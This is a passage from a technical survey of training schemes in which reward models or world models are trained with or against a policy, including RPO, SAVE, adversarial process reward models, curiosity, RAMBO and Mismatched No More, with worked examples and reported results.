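$$\max_\pi \min_R \Big\{ c\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y) - R(x, y')\big] - c\,\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}_D(R) \Big\}.$$

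Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the recorded comparisons. The weight $c$ sets the strength of the adversary. The reward model is trained with the opposite sign to the policy, and fitting the comparisons constrains it.

Training two networks on this objective would bring back the cycles and unequal step sizes of gradient descent-ascent. Liu and colleagues avoid them by exchanging the max and the min. If the reward comes first, the best policy has a known formula, $\pi_R(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta} / Z_R(x)$. Solving this for the reward gives

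$$R(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_R(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_R(x).$$

The best policy's return, after the penalty, is $\beta \log Z_R(x)$ on average. Subtracting the reference's reward cancels this term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta \log Z_R(x) - R(x, y')\big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_R(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\Big].$$

The $\log Z_R$ terms also cancel in the comparison loss, which depends only on differences. What remains contains no separate reward model. Leaving out a constant, the loss for a policy with parameters $\theta$ is

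$$L(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_D\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big) - c\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\right].$$

The first term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model. The second term comes from pessimism about the reward. It is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the reference's replies, so it trains the policy to imitate the reference. Liu and colleagues call the combination RPO.

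This doesn't contradict the proof that an opposite-signed game has no ordinary loss. In that proof, $\theta$ and $\phi$ vary independently. Here the policy is always the best response to the reward, so only one of them is free.

The exchange requires the set of possible rewards to be compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. The objective must also be convex-like in the reward. This means that for any two rewards and any weighting of them, the set must contain a single reward whose objective value is, for every policy, no higher than the weighted average of the two rewards' values. Linear reward models with bounded parameters meet these conditions. The functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent usually don't form a convex set, so the convex-like condition isn't guaranteed for them. The policy must be free to assign any probabilities to the replies that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$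 can produce. The divergence penalty then ensures that the policy found in the exchanged order also solves the original problem.

Liu and colleagues use a small example to show what the extra term does. The three possible replies, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data consist of one comparison, in which A beat B. The reference model gives A and B equal probability, so DPO minimises $\log\big(1 + (\pi(B)/\pi(A))^\beta\big)$. Any policy that never writes B achieves the minimum, including one that writes A half the time and C the other half. Adding $-\log \pi(A)$ to the loss makes always writing A the only solution.

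They also prove a bound on the difference in true return between their policy and any other policy that the comparisons cover well. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons, and the suggested $c$ shrinks at the same rate, so the adversary weakens as $N$ grows. However, the constants are very large. One factor is $(1 + e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, which is about 22,000 even for $R = 5$. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is in the set the method searches.

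In the experiments, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ was the preferred replies in the dataset. Liu and colleagues trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters, keeping the other settings the same for DPO and RPO:

| Measure | DPO, first model | RPO, first model | DPO, second model | RPO, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
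| Win rate of RPO over DPO on held-out prompts | – | 56% | – | 54% |

GPT-4 judged all three measures. The win rates in the last row come from 150 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so neither clearly differs from 50%. The effect on training is clearer, since DPO steadily lowered the probability of even the preferred replies, while RPO kept it notably higher.

### Optimism with the other sign

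Pessimism makes sense if nobody will collect more data. If people keep comparing the policy's new replies, overrating an untried reply does less harm. The policy will write it, someone will judge it, and the next fit of the reward model will correct the score. Underrating it can be worse, because the policy may then never try it.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) put both cases into one formula in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. They fit the reward to the comparisons and add or subtract a multiple of the return that the best policy could get from it. Adding the term to the loss favours rewards that promise little, for offline data, and subtracting it favours rewards that promise a lot, for online collection. They fix the zero point by requiring a reference policy to have an average reward of zero. The same algebra as before then gives

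$$L(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_D\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big) \mp c\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\right],$$

with minus for pessimism and plus for optimism. The pessimistic version imitates the reference's replies, while the optimistic version makes them less likely and so pushes the policy towards something else.

Suppose action 1 won 70% of comparisons, $\beta = 1$, and both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ choose evenly between the two actions. The comparison loss alone gives $p = 0.7$. With $c = 0.25$, the pessimistic version gives $(0.7 + 0.125)/1.25 = 0.66$ and the optimistic version gives $(0.7 - 0.125)/0.75 \approx 0.77$. The optimistic version needs a tighter limit on $c$ because, when $c$ is above 0.6 in this example, the loss keeps falling as the probability of action 2 goes to zero, and the comparisons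 that action 2 won no longer prevent this.

The choice of reference matters as much as the sign. If $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the distribution of preferred replies, it takes action 1 70% of the time, and neither version moves $p$ from 0.7. The term then affects only replies that the data don't cover, like reply C in the three-reply example.

### Reward models that learn from the policy's replies

Several recent systems update the reward model while a large language model trains, with reported gains over a frozen reward model. The cause of these gains is unclear, because the updated reward model trains on fresh replies from the policy, and fresh data might help even if nothing pushes the scores of those replies down.

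Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, describe a system called SAVE that uses no new human labels. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 replies. The reward model scores them, and an extra output $V(x)$ estimates the average score for that prompt. Replies above $V(x)$ form a set $Y^+$, and replies below it form a set $Y^-$. The reward model then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|Y^+|} \sum_{y \in Y^+} \log \frac{e^{R_\phi(y)}}{e^{\mathrm{sg}(V)} + \sum_{y' \in Y^+} e^{R_\phi(y')}} \;-\; \log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sg}(V)}}{e^{\mathrm{sg}(V)} + \sum_{y \in Y^-} e^{R_\phi(y)}}.$$

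With $V = 0$ and two replies that score 1 and −1, the slopes of the loss are about −0.27 and 0.27, so a gradient step raises the higher score and lowers the other by the same amount. This widens the gap between the scores and reinforces the reward model's existing ranking. If the higher score was already too high, the step raises it further.

To limit such mistakes, the system filters out replies whose scores are close to the anchor. At first, a reply must score at least 1.1 points above or below $V(x)$ to count. The threshold falls to zero halfway through training.

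Wang and colleagues present the system as a minimax game. Let $\ell(\theta, \phi)$ be the reward model's expected loss on the policy's replies, including the squared error of $V$. The joint objective is

$$\min_\phi \max_\theta \Big\{ \ell(\theta, \phi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}.$$

In the actual program, the policy doesn't maximise this expression. It maximises its score as in ordinary RLHF. Wang and colleagues prove that a small step of this kind also raises the joint objective if three conditions hold at the current parameters:

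- The step increases the average squared error of the reward model on the policy's replies.
- The reward model's loss rises by at least some positive multiple $k$ of that increase.
- The growth in the divergence penalty is smaller than $k$ times that increase.

The proof is short because the conditions contain most of the conclusion. The loss rises by at least $k$ times the increase in error, and the penalty subtracts less than that, so the total rises. The first condition means that the policy is already exploiting the reward model's errors. The second is doubtful for a loss without outside labels, because a reward model that is wrong and very confident has a large error but a small loss.

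The reward model's update isn't an exact gradient of the joint objective either. It uses a stop-gradient surrogate with two parts. The ranking loss updates the scores while holding $V$ constant, and the loss for $V$ updates only the extra output while holding the scores constant. If the ranking loss didn't hold $V$ constant, training could reduce it by moving the anchor $V$ instead of the scores. The surrogate also ignores the effect of $\phi$ on which replies fall into each set.

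So the return has no direct gradient in $\phi$, as in the stop-gradient row of the table of signs. The anchor is each prompt's average score and whatever the reward model learned from human preferences before this stage. Adding the same constant to the scores and to $V$ does not change the objective, so it has the difference form, with the policy's average as the reference.

Wang and colleagues started from a reward model with 3 billion parameters and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks:

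| Further training of the reward model | With a 3-billion-parameter policy | With a 4-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on recorded preferences | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE with the policy training | 76.7 | 77.3 |

With the larger policy, 0.5 points of the 1.3-point gain remain when the policy is frozen. The other 0.8 points depend on training the policy, which fits the idea that a changing policy supplies more useful replies. But almost two thirds of that 0.8 comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench. Switching the reinforcement-learning algorithm to GSPO lowers the average score to 76.5, so the choice of algorithm matters as much as freezing the policy.

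The policies improved more than the reward models did. When the larger policy was trained against the frozen initial reward model, its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 30.2%, slightly below its 31.9% before reinforcement learning. Training both together gave 33.5%. Training a new policy on the finished reward model gave 33.9%, and this method also scored highest on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 measure for both policies. A better reward model therefore seems to help even if it isn't updated while the policy trains. SAVE raised the training time from 26 to 29 hours.

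R2M, a system by Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while it writes. Wang and colleagues describe this as letting the reward model adapt to the policy during training, which is closer to cooperation than to a contest. In their comparison, R2M raised the larger policy's Arena-Hard win rate over the frozen reward model from 30.2% to 32.6%, but its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 51.7% to 52.0%. For the smaller policy, the Arena-Hard rate fell from 2.2% to 1.9%. Because the hidden states depend on $\theta$, the reward does too. A program that treats those states as constants omits the direct term of the policy gradient. If the program differentiates through them instead, training can raise the policy's score by changing the hidden states without improving the replies.

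URPO, from Lu and colleagues, trains a single network as both policy and reward model, without giving the two roles opposite signs. The network is rewarded for judgements that agree with recorded human preferences and for correct answers to checkable problems. On open-ended prompts, it scores its own replies, and the recorded preferences and checkable answers anchor those scores. Lu and colleagues report better instruction following and reasoning than with a separate, frozen reward model. Freezing is not the only difference between the two setups, though, because in URPO the weights that generate the replies also learn from the preference data.

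### An opponent that writes mistakes

An opposing objective is easier to justify when something other than the two models determines which outputs are correct. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses this approach for mathematics. A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The opposing model, a generator, is trained to rewrite a correct step into an incorrect one that the reward model will accept. A program then compares the new step with the original, using symbolic algebra, numerical checks and other tests, and labels the new step right or wrong.

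| Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's payoff | Reward model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Accepts | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Rejects | −1 | −1 |

For wrong steps, the reward model's payoff is 1 minus twice the generator's, so raising one lowers the other. For correct steps, the generator loses a point whether or not the reward model accepts the step, and the reward model gains by accepting. The game as a whole is therefore not zero-sum. A reward model that rejected everything would do badly, because half of its training examples are correct steps from the dataset. The other half are wrong steps from the current generator and from past versions, which are included so that the reward model can still detect older kinds of error.

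Both models have 8 billion parameters and take turns, with five gradient steps each. Juneja and colleagues use optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which resembles the cheaper form of extragradient. With $z$ for both sets of parameters and $G(z)$ for the two players' gradients, each written for minimisation, the update is

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\big(2G(z_t) - G(z_{t-1})\big).$$

The paper claims fast convergence to a unique equilibrium because entropy and divergence terms make each player's objective strongly concave in its own policy. That doesn't guarantee convergence in a game that isn't zero-sum. For example, if two players maximise $-x^2/2 + 2xy$ and $-y^2/2 + 2xy$, each objective is strongly concave in the player's own variable, but gradient ascent from $x = y = 1$ makes both variables grow without limit. The argument also applies to probabilities, not network weights, and the paper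 says that it doesn't claim to find the equilibrium.

The generator's errors became subtler during training. In a problem about a die, it miscounted the odd faces after 500 steps. After 1,000 steps it misread the rules, and after 3,000 it averaged two probabilities that needed different weights. The reward model still missed some errors, such as using a convergence test for alternating series on a series that doesn't alternate term by term.

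Juneja and colleagues tested the reward model by using it to guide four other language models on five sets of mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest reward model trained without an opponent, but the accuracies they list for each model and problem set give an average gain of about 2.3 points. They also froze the trained reward models and used them to train a 12-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the MATH500 problems reached 86.8% with the adversarial reward model, 83.0% with ReST-MCTS and 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers alone.

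The generator only supplies hard examples and isn't deployed. The policy that solves problems trains later, on a fixed reward. This avoids the flat scores seen at the end of GAIL, because the checking program still distinguishes right steps from wrong ones. Removing the optimistic update or the entropy bonus lowered performance by 4 to 6 points, so the details of the optimisation matter. But no run used a frozen generator, so the experiments can't show how much of the gain comes from the generator adapting and how much from having many labelled errors.

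The comparison of DPO with RPO comes closest to isolating the effect of the opposing sign, because the two methods use the same comparisons and settings and differ only in the pessimistic term. RPO's gains are small, and the term is also an ordinary imitation loss, which might help for reasons unrelated to pessimism. For a reward model that trains online, a clean test would multiply the return in the reward model's loss by a coefficient and compare runs with positive, zero and negative values. All three runs would need the same number of fresh replies and the same labelling procedure. Any gain that also appeared with a zero coefficient would come from the data.

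## Training a world model with or against a policy

A world model is usually easier to correct than a reward model, because each real action reveals the true next observation without extra labeling, whereas a reward model needs a person or a checking program to judge each reply. The return can still enter the world model's training with either sign. An older method sets the world model and the policy against each other without using any reward.

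### Curiosity

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, describes a scheme he published in 1990 for exploring without external reward. A world model learns to predict what follows each action, and the policy (he calls it the controller) receives the model's prediction error as its reward. Surprising actions bring high reward until the model learns to predict their results, and then the policy tries other actions.

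Let $\ell_\phi(h) = -\sum_i \log p_\phi(o_i \mid h_{<i} a_i)$ be the model's error on a history. (The first version used squared errors.) The shared objective is the average error on real histories, $F(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}[\ell_\phi(h)]$. The policy raises it and the model lowers it, using the gradients

$$\nabla_\theta F = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_\phi(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h)\right], \qquad \nabla_\phi F = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(o_i \mid h_{<i} a_i)\Big].$$

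This is the opposite-signed loss for a reward model, with $\ell_\phi$ in place of $R_\phi$. Here, though, the model is trained to lower its error on real histories, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood training. The policy affects the model only by determining which histories the model learns from, so training the two against each other doesn't push the model away from the truth.

Schmidhuber's original program computed the policy's gradient by backpropagating the error through the model into the policy. This pathwise gradient relies on the model's derivatives being accurate. He notes that the idea doesn't depend on a particular learning algorithm.

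He also argues that generative adversarial networks are a special case in which each episode has one action, an image, and the policy's only input is random noise. In a fixed share of episodes, a real image from a collection replaces the policy's image. The environment returns 1 if the image belongs to the collection and 0 otherwise. The model predicts this number, so it learns to tell real images from generated ones. The policy maximises the model's error, so it learns to produce images that look real. The two objectives do match, though Schmidhuber has a stake in this argument because it gives his own work priority.

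The 1990 scheme can fail when the environment is random. Suppose button 1 always switches on a lamp, and button 2 shows the result of a fair coin toss. An untrained model gives every outcome a probability of 0.5, so its error, which is the policy's reward, is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for both buttons. Training brings the error for button 1 towards zero, but the error for the coin stays at 0.69, so the policy ends up pressing button 2 forever. Schmidhuber's example is an agent stuck in front of a television that shows white noise. The policy also gets stuck on patterns that are predictable in principle but too complex for the model. Image generation avoids the problem because the environment's response to a given image is deterministic.

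In 1991 he changed the policy's reward from the model's error to the improvement in that error. If an update raises the model's probability for the lamp from 0.5 to 0.8, its error falls from 0.69 to 0.22, and the policy gets a reward of 0.47 for pressing button 1. The coin gives no reward on average, however long the policy watches it. Once the model has learned about the lamp, neither button gives a reward. The model still minimises its error, but the policy no longer maximises that error, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

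A version from 1995 rewarded the policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after each new observation. One from 1997 restored the zero-sum form with two policies that bet on the outcomes of experiments. They run an experiment only if they predict different outcomes, and the winner takes reward from the loser. A related method, *SOMBRL* (Bhavya, Treven and colleagues, 2025), adds the agent's epistemic uncertainty to the task reward. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty that more data could remove, so there is none about the flip of a coin known to be fair.

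### How errors in the dynamics bias the policy gradient

A curious policy trains on real histories. If the histories come from the model instead, the model's errors enter the policy's gradient. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, derive an exact formula for the effect on the return. Let $V_\phi(s)$ be the policy's expected discounted return from state $s$ in the model. Let $d(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ in the real environment. If the rewards are the same in both, then

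$$J(\theta,\phi) - J^*(\theta) = \gamma \sum_{s,a} d(s,a) \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_\phi}\left[V_\phi(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu}\left[V_\phi(s')\right] \Big).$$

An error therefore matters only in situations the policy reaches, and only if it changes the average value of the next state, so confusing two equally valuable states does no harm.

The formula also shows how errors grow with the horizon. The discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can also reach $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the model misplaces at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability at each step, its predicted return can therefore be off by up to $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

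Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and in reality it never falls. The model gives it a 0.1% chance of falling at each step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the true return is 10 and the model's is 9.91. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the true return is 100 and the model's is about 91. The error grows about a hundredfold when the horizon becomes ten times longer.

The bias in the policy's gradient is the gradient of the gap, $\nabla_\theta (J - J^*)$, so an error in the return is harmless if the return's gradient is still correct. This bias can also grow with the horizon. Suppose a robot chooses between a task that pays 0.6 immediately and a walk that pays 1 if it stays upright for the whole distance. Its chance of staying upright at each step is 0.999 in reality but 0.99 in the model. The policy chooses the walk with probability $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta) = 0.5$.

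| Length of the walk | True chance of success | Model's chance of success | True gradient | Gradient from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.098 | 0.076 |
| 100 steps | 0.905 | 0.366 | 0.076 | −0.058 |

The error per step is the same in both rows. It only slows learning on the short walk, but on the long walk it teaches the robot to avoid the better option.

For this reason, many programs start their simulations from recorded states, stop after a few steps, and use a critic to estimate the rest of the return. Rigter and colleagues simulated two or five steps. Eysenbach and colleagues used a single step in their robot experiments, and found that performance on a drawer-opening task steadily worsened as simulations got longer. Short simulations still leave some bias, because the critic also makes errors.

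### Choosing the model by its worst error

If an engineer knew $d$ and $V_\phi$, she could choose the model that makes the gap zero. Voloshin and colleagues replace these unknowns with the worst case over two sets of functions. Let $D$ be the distribution of recorded states and actions. The set $\mathcal{W}$ contains candidates for the ratio $d/D$, which corrects for the difference between the recorded situations and those the new policy will reach. The set $\mathcal{V}$ contains candidate value functions. The loss for one pair is

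$$\mathcal{L}(w, V, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D\mu}\Big[w(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s} \sim p_\phi}\left[V(\tilde{s})\right] - V(s')\Big)\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the recorded next state. Minimax Model Learning picks the model $\hat\phi$ with the smallest worst-case $|\mathcal{L}|$, and guarantees that

$$|J(\theta, \hat\phi) - J^*(\theta)| \le \gamma\, \min_\phi \max_{w \in \mathcal{W},\, V \in \mathcal{V}} |\mathcal{L}(w, V, \phi)|.$$

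If the sets contain the true ratio and the model's value function, the real gap equals $\gamma|\mathcal{L}|$ for that pair, so it can't exceed the maximum over all pairs. A policy trained to be optimal in the model falls short of the best policy in the real environment by at most twice this bound, because the model can underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the trained one, each by at most this bound.

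The model's opponent here is a test that looks for its most costly error. The return doesn't enter the model's loss with either sign, so nothing makes the model optimistic or pessimistic. The gradient in $\phi$, up to the sign of $\mathcal{L}$, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[w(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s} \sim p_\phi}\left[V(\tilde{s})\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\tilde{s} \mid s, a)\right]\Big].$$

Unless the sets contain the right functions, the bound needs an extra error term. Larger sets are more likely to contain them but also tend to make the worst case worse. The ratio is also infinite for any action the policy might take but the records never include.

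### Pessimism where the records run out

RAMBO, the method of Rigter and colleagues, is designed for policies trained entirely from records. It starts from the problem

$$\max_\theta \min_{\phi \in \mathcal{M}_D} J(\theta, \phi), \qquad \mathcal{M}_D = \Big\{\phi : \mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{TV}(p_{\mathrm{MLE}},\, p_\phi)^2\right] \le \xi\Big\}.$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{MLE}}$ is the maximum-likelihood model, and the total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. The allowed models must agree closely with $p_{\mathrm{MLE}}$ on recorded situations, but they can predict anything elsewhere.

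Earlier theory, which Rigter and colleagues cite, gives two guarantees for an exact solution. First, with high probability the true environment is in the set, so the worst-case return is a lower bound on the true return. Second, the policy is nearly as good as any other policy that the records cover. The bound on the difference is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and to the square root of a coverage number. That number is at most the largest ratio between how often the other policy visits a situation and how often the records contain it.

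The program approximates this problem in four steps:

1. Fit the model to the records by maximum likelihood. It consists of several networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Simulate short histories from recorded states, using the current policy and model, and store the recent ones.
3. Update the policy and its critic on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps.
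4. Simulate new steps and update the model to lower the policy's return while still fitting the records. Then go back to step 2.

The policy follows its usual gradient in step 3. In step 4, the gradient of the model's loss is

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(s', r \mid s, a)\right].$$

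The first part is the score-function gradient for a sampled world model, with a baseline. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$, so the bracket measures whether the simulated outcome was better or worse than expected. Both $V$ and $Q$ come from the critic trained for the policy. The program subtracts the batch mean from the brackets and divides by their standard deviation. This makes $\lambda$ easier to set across tasks, but the adversary's real strength then changes during training.

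Suppose the thermostat's records contain ten trials with the heater on, nine of which warmed the room, and none with it off. The fitted model correctly predicts a probability of 0.9 for "on". For "off" it predicts 0.95, but the true probability is 0.1. A policy trained on this model learns to keep the heater off, and its true return falls to 0.1. With RAMBO's loss, the adversarial term lowers the prediction for "off" as long as the policy keeps choosing it, and there are no records of "off" to counteract this. Once the prediction falls below the one for "on", the policy switches. The adversarial term has almost no effect on predictions that are backed by records. With $\lambda = 0.0003$ and without the rescaling, the probability for "on" settles at 0.89997.

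The guarantees don't apply to this program, because it replaces the limit $\xi$ with a fixed $\lambda$ and the total variation distance with the likelihood. The evidence for it is therefore experimental. Rigter and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot data, with five runs per dataset. The table gives total scores over twelve datasets of simulated robots walking or running and six of a robot navigating a maze. A score of 100 on a single dataset corresponds to expert performance. MOReL and COMBO also use world models, but CQL doesn't.

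| Method | Locomotion, 12 datasets | Mazes, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO, best of three settings per dataset | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen from the records alone | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| RAMBO without the adversarial term | 694.4 | 45.8 |
| MOReL | 773.0 | 0.0 |
| COMBO | 769.7 | 137.6 |
| CQL | 767.4 | 303.6 |

The first row has an advantage over the third because it uses the best of three settings for each dataset, which partly selects for lucky results. The second row is a fairer comparison on locomotion, where it still scores 91 points higher than the third, but on the mazes it scores lower than the version with no adversary. One of the three settings was $\lambda = 0$, and it did best on some datasets.

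RAMBO did worse on data that included expert behaviour. On such data for a simulated two-legged walker, it scored 68.3, while a simpler method without a model scored 110.1. All these comparisons are with methods available by early 2022, so they don't show where RAMBO would rank today.

Rigter and colleagues suggest that it may help to introduce pessimism gradually, as RAMBO does by starting with an optimistic model. COMBO instead lowers the value estimates directly, which in a small test problem created false peaks where the policy got stuck. RAMBO scored 1.49 on this problem and COMBO scored 1.41, over 20 runs.

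### One lower bound for both

If the model and policy both maximize the plain learned return, the model can raise it simply by predicting good outcomes. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach et al.) avoids this by changing the reward so that the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true return.

Let $P_\phi(h \mid \theta)$ be the probability of a history when the policy acts in the model. If every reward is positive,

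$$
\begin{aligned}
\log J^*(\theta) &= \log \sum_h P_\phi(h \mid \theta)\, \frac{P(h \mid \theta)}{P_\phi(h \mid \theta)}\, R(h) \\
&\ge \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P_\phi}\Big[\log R(h) + \log \frac{P(h \mid \theta)}{P_\phi(h \mid \theta)}\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P_\phi}\Big[\log R(h) + \sum_i \log \frac{\mu(o_i \mid h_{<i} a_i)}{p_\phi(o_i \mid h_{<i} a_i)}\Big] = \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi).
\end{aligned}
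$$

The first line multiplies and divides by the model's probability. The second uses Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms). The policy's probabilities cancel in the third line because they are the same in the model and the real environment.

For discounted rewards, Eysenbach and colleagues imagine stopping the episode at a random step, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ for step $t$. The return is then $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the expected reward at the stopping point. Applying Jensen's inequality to both the stopping point and the history gives an altered reward for each step:

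$$\tilde{r}(s,a,s') = (1-\gamma) \log r(s,a) + \log \frac{\mu(s' \mid s,a)}{p_\phi(s' \mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma).$$

The ratio lowers the reward for steps that are likelier in the model than in reality. Let $G(h)$ stand for the expression in the brackets of $\mathcal{L}$. Both players ascend the same objective:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[G(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h)\right], \qquad \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[G(h)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(h)\right].$$

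A loss for both is $-B_\theta B_\phi\, \mathrm{sg}(G)$, the same-sign loss for a world model with $G$ as the reward.

Suppose a weak heater warms the room half the time, a warm room is worth 1 and a cold one 0.1. The policy always switches the heater on, so the true return is 0.55. The last column gives $e^{\mathcal{L}}$, which is the lower bound on the return itself:

| Model's chance of warming | Return in the model with the original reward | Lower bound on the true return |
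|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The model that maximizes the bound is far too optimistic: it predicts that the heater works 91% of the time. In general, the best model scales each history's true probability in proportion to its reward. With the original reward, this model overestimates the policy's return. The altered reward corrects for the optimism, so the bound equals the true return exactly at this model, and any further optimism lowers the bound.

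This ceiling makes the shared sign safe. Changing the model can raise $\mathcal{L}$ only as far as $\log J^*(\theta)$, which doesn't depend on $\phi$. Raising $\mathcal{L}$ further requires a better policy. A reward model trained with the same sign and no data has no such limit.

The protection depends on the ratio of real to simulated probability, which a classifier has to estimate. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the bound holds only if the classifier is perfect. If it isn't, the model can increase the objective it shares with the policy by generating unrealistic steps that the classifier mislabels as real.

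### Why the older objective seeks risk

An earlier method, VMBPO, also trains both on one objective. It comes from Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, who treat a high reward as evidence that the agent acted optimally. For a baseline policy $\pi$, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t \eta\, r(s_t, a_t) - \log\frac{q_c(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} - \log\frac{q_d(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\mu(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}\Big].$$

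Here $q_c$ is a new policy, $q_d$ is the model and $\eta$ sets the weight of the reward. Training first improves $q_c$ and $q_d$ together, then moves $\pi$ towards $q_c$ using only simulated data. The best model multiplies each true probability by $e^{V(s')}$ and rescales, so it is optimistic too. For the weak heater with $\eta = 1$, this model gives a 71% chance of warming.

The formula resembles $\mathcal{L}$ but has the reward where $\mathcal{L}$ has its logarithm. It is a lower bound on $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\eta R}]$, and that quantity is itself an upper bound on $\eta\, \mathbb{E}[R]$, again by Jensen's inequality. Eysenbach and colleagues use a standard expansion to show what the difference means for small $\eta$:

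$$\frac{1}{\eta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\eta R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\eta}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}(R).$$

The objective therefore favors variance. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. The risky action's average reward is 0.9. At $\eta = 1$, the left side is 1 for the safe action and 1.26 for the risky one, so training pushes the policy toward the worse action. At $\eta = 0.1$, the risky action's value falls to 0.94, and training pushes the policy toward the safe one.

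Eysenbach and colleagues found the same preference in a test with three states. One state gave slightly more reward than another, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. VMBPO learned to go to the windy state, while their own method learned to choose the state with the higher average return.

### When the model follows the policy's data

In many systems, the world model gets no gradient from the return. It fits the data the policy collects, so the policy still influences it indirectly. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) describes such training as a game between a policy player and a model player.

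Either player can be the leader. If the policy leads, the model refits to the policy's latest histories before each small policy step. If the model leads, the policy trains fully on the current model before each small change to it. Having the model lead requires less fresh real data, which the policy-led version needs constantly, but it gives the policy more time to exploit each model's errors.

A leading policy should also account for the model's response. Suppose a crude model of the original thermostat predicts the same chance of warming, $\phi$, whether the heater is on or off. The learned return is then $\phi$ for every policy, so the gradient in $\theta$ with $\phi$ held fixed is zero and the policy doesn't improve. But the best fit to the policy's data is $\phi^*(\theta) = 0.1 + 0.8\,\theta$, which changes with the policy. Including that change gives a slope of 0.8, the same as the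 slope of the true return. Danskin's theorem doesn't remove this extra term, because the two players have different objectives. If the model makes separate predictions for "on" and "off", the best fit no longer depends on the policy, and the gradient with the model held fixed is correct.

### Accurate models and useful models

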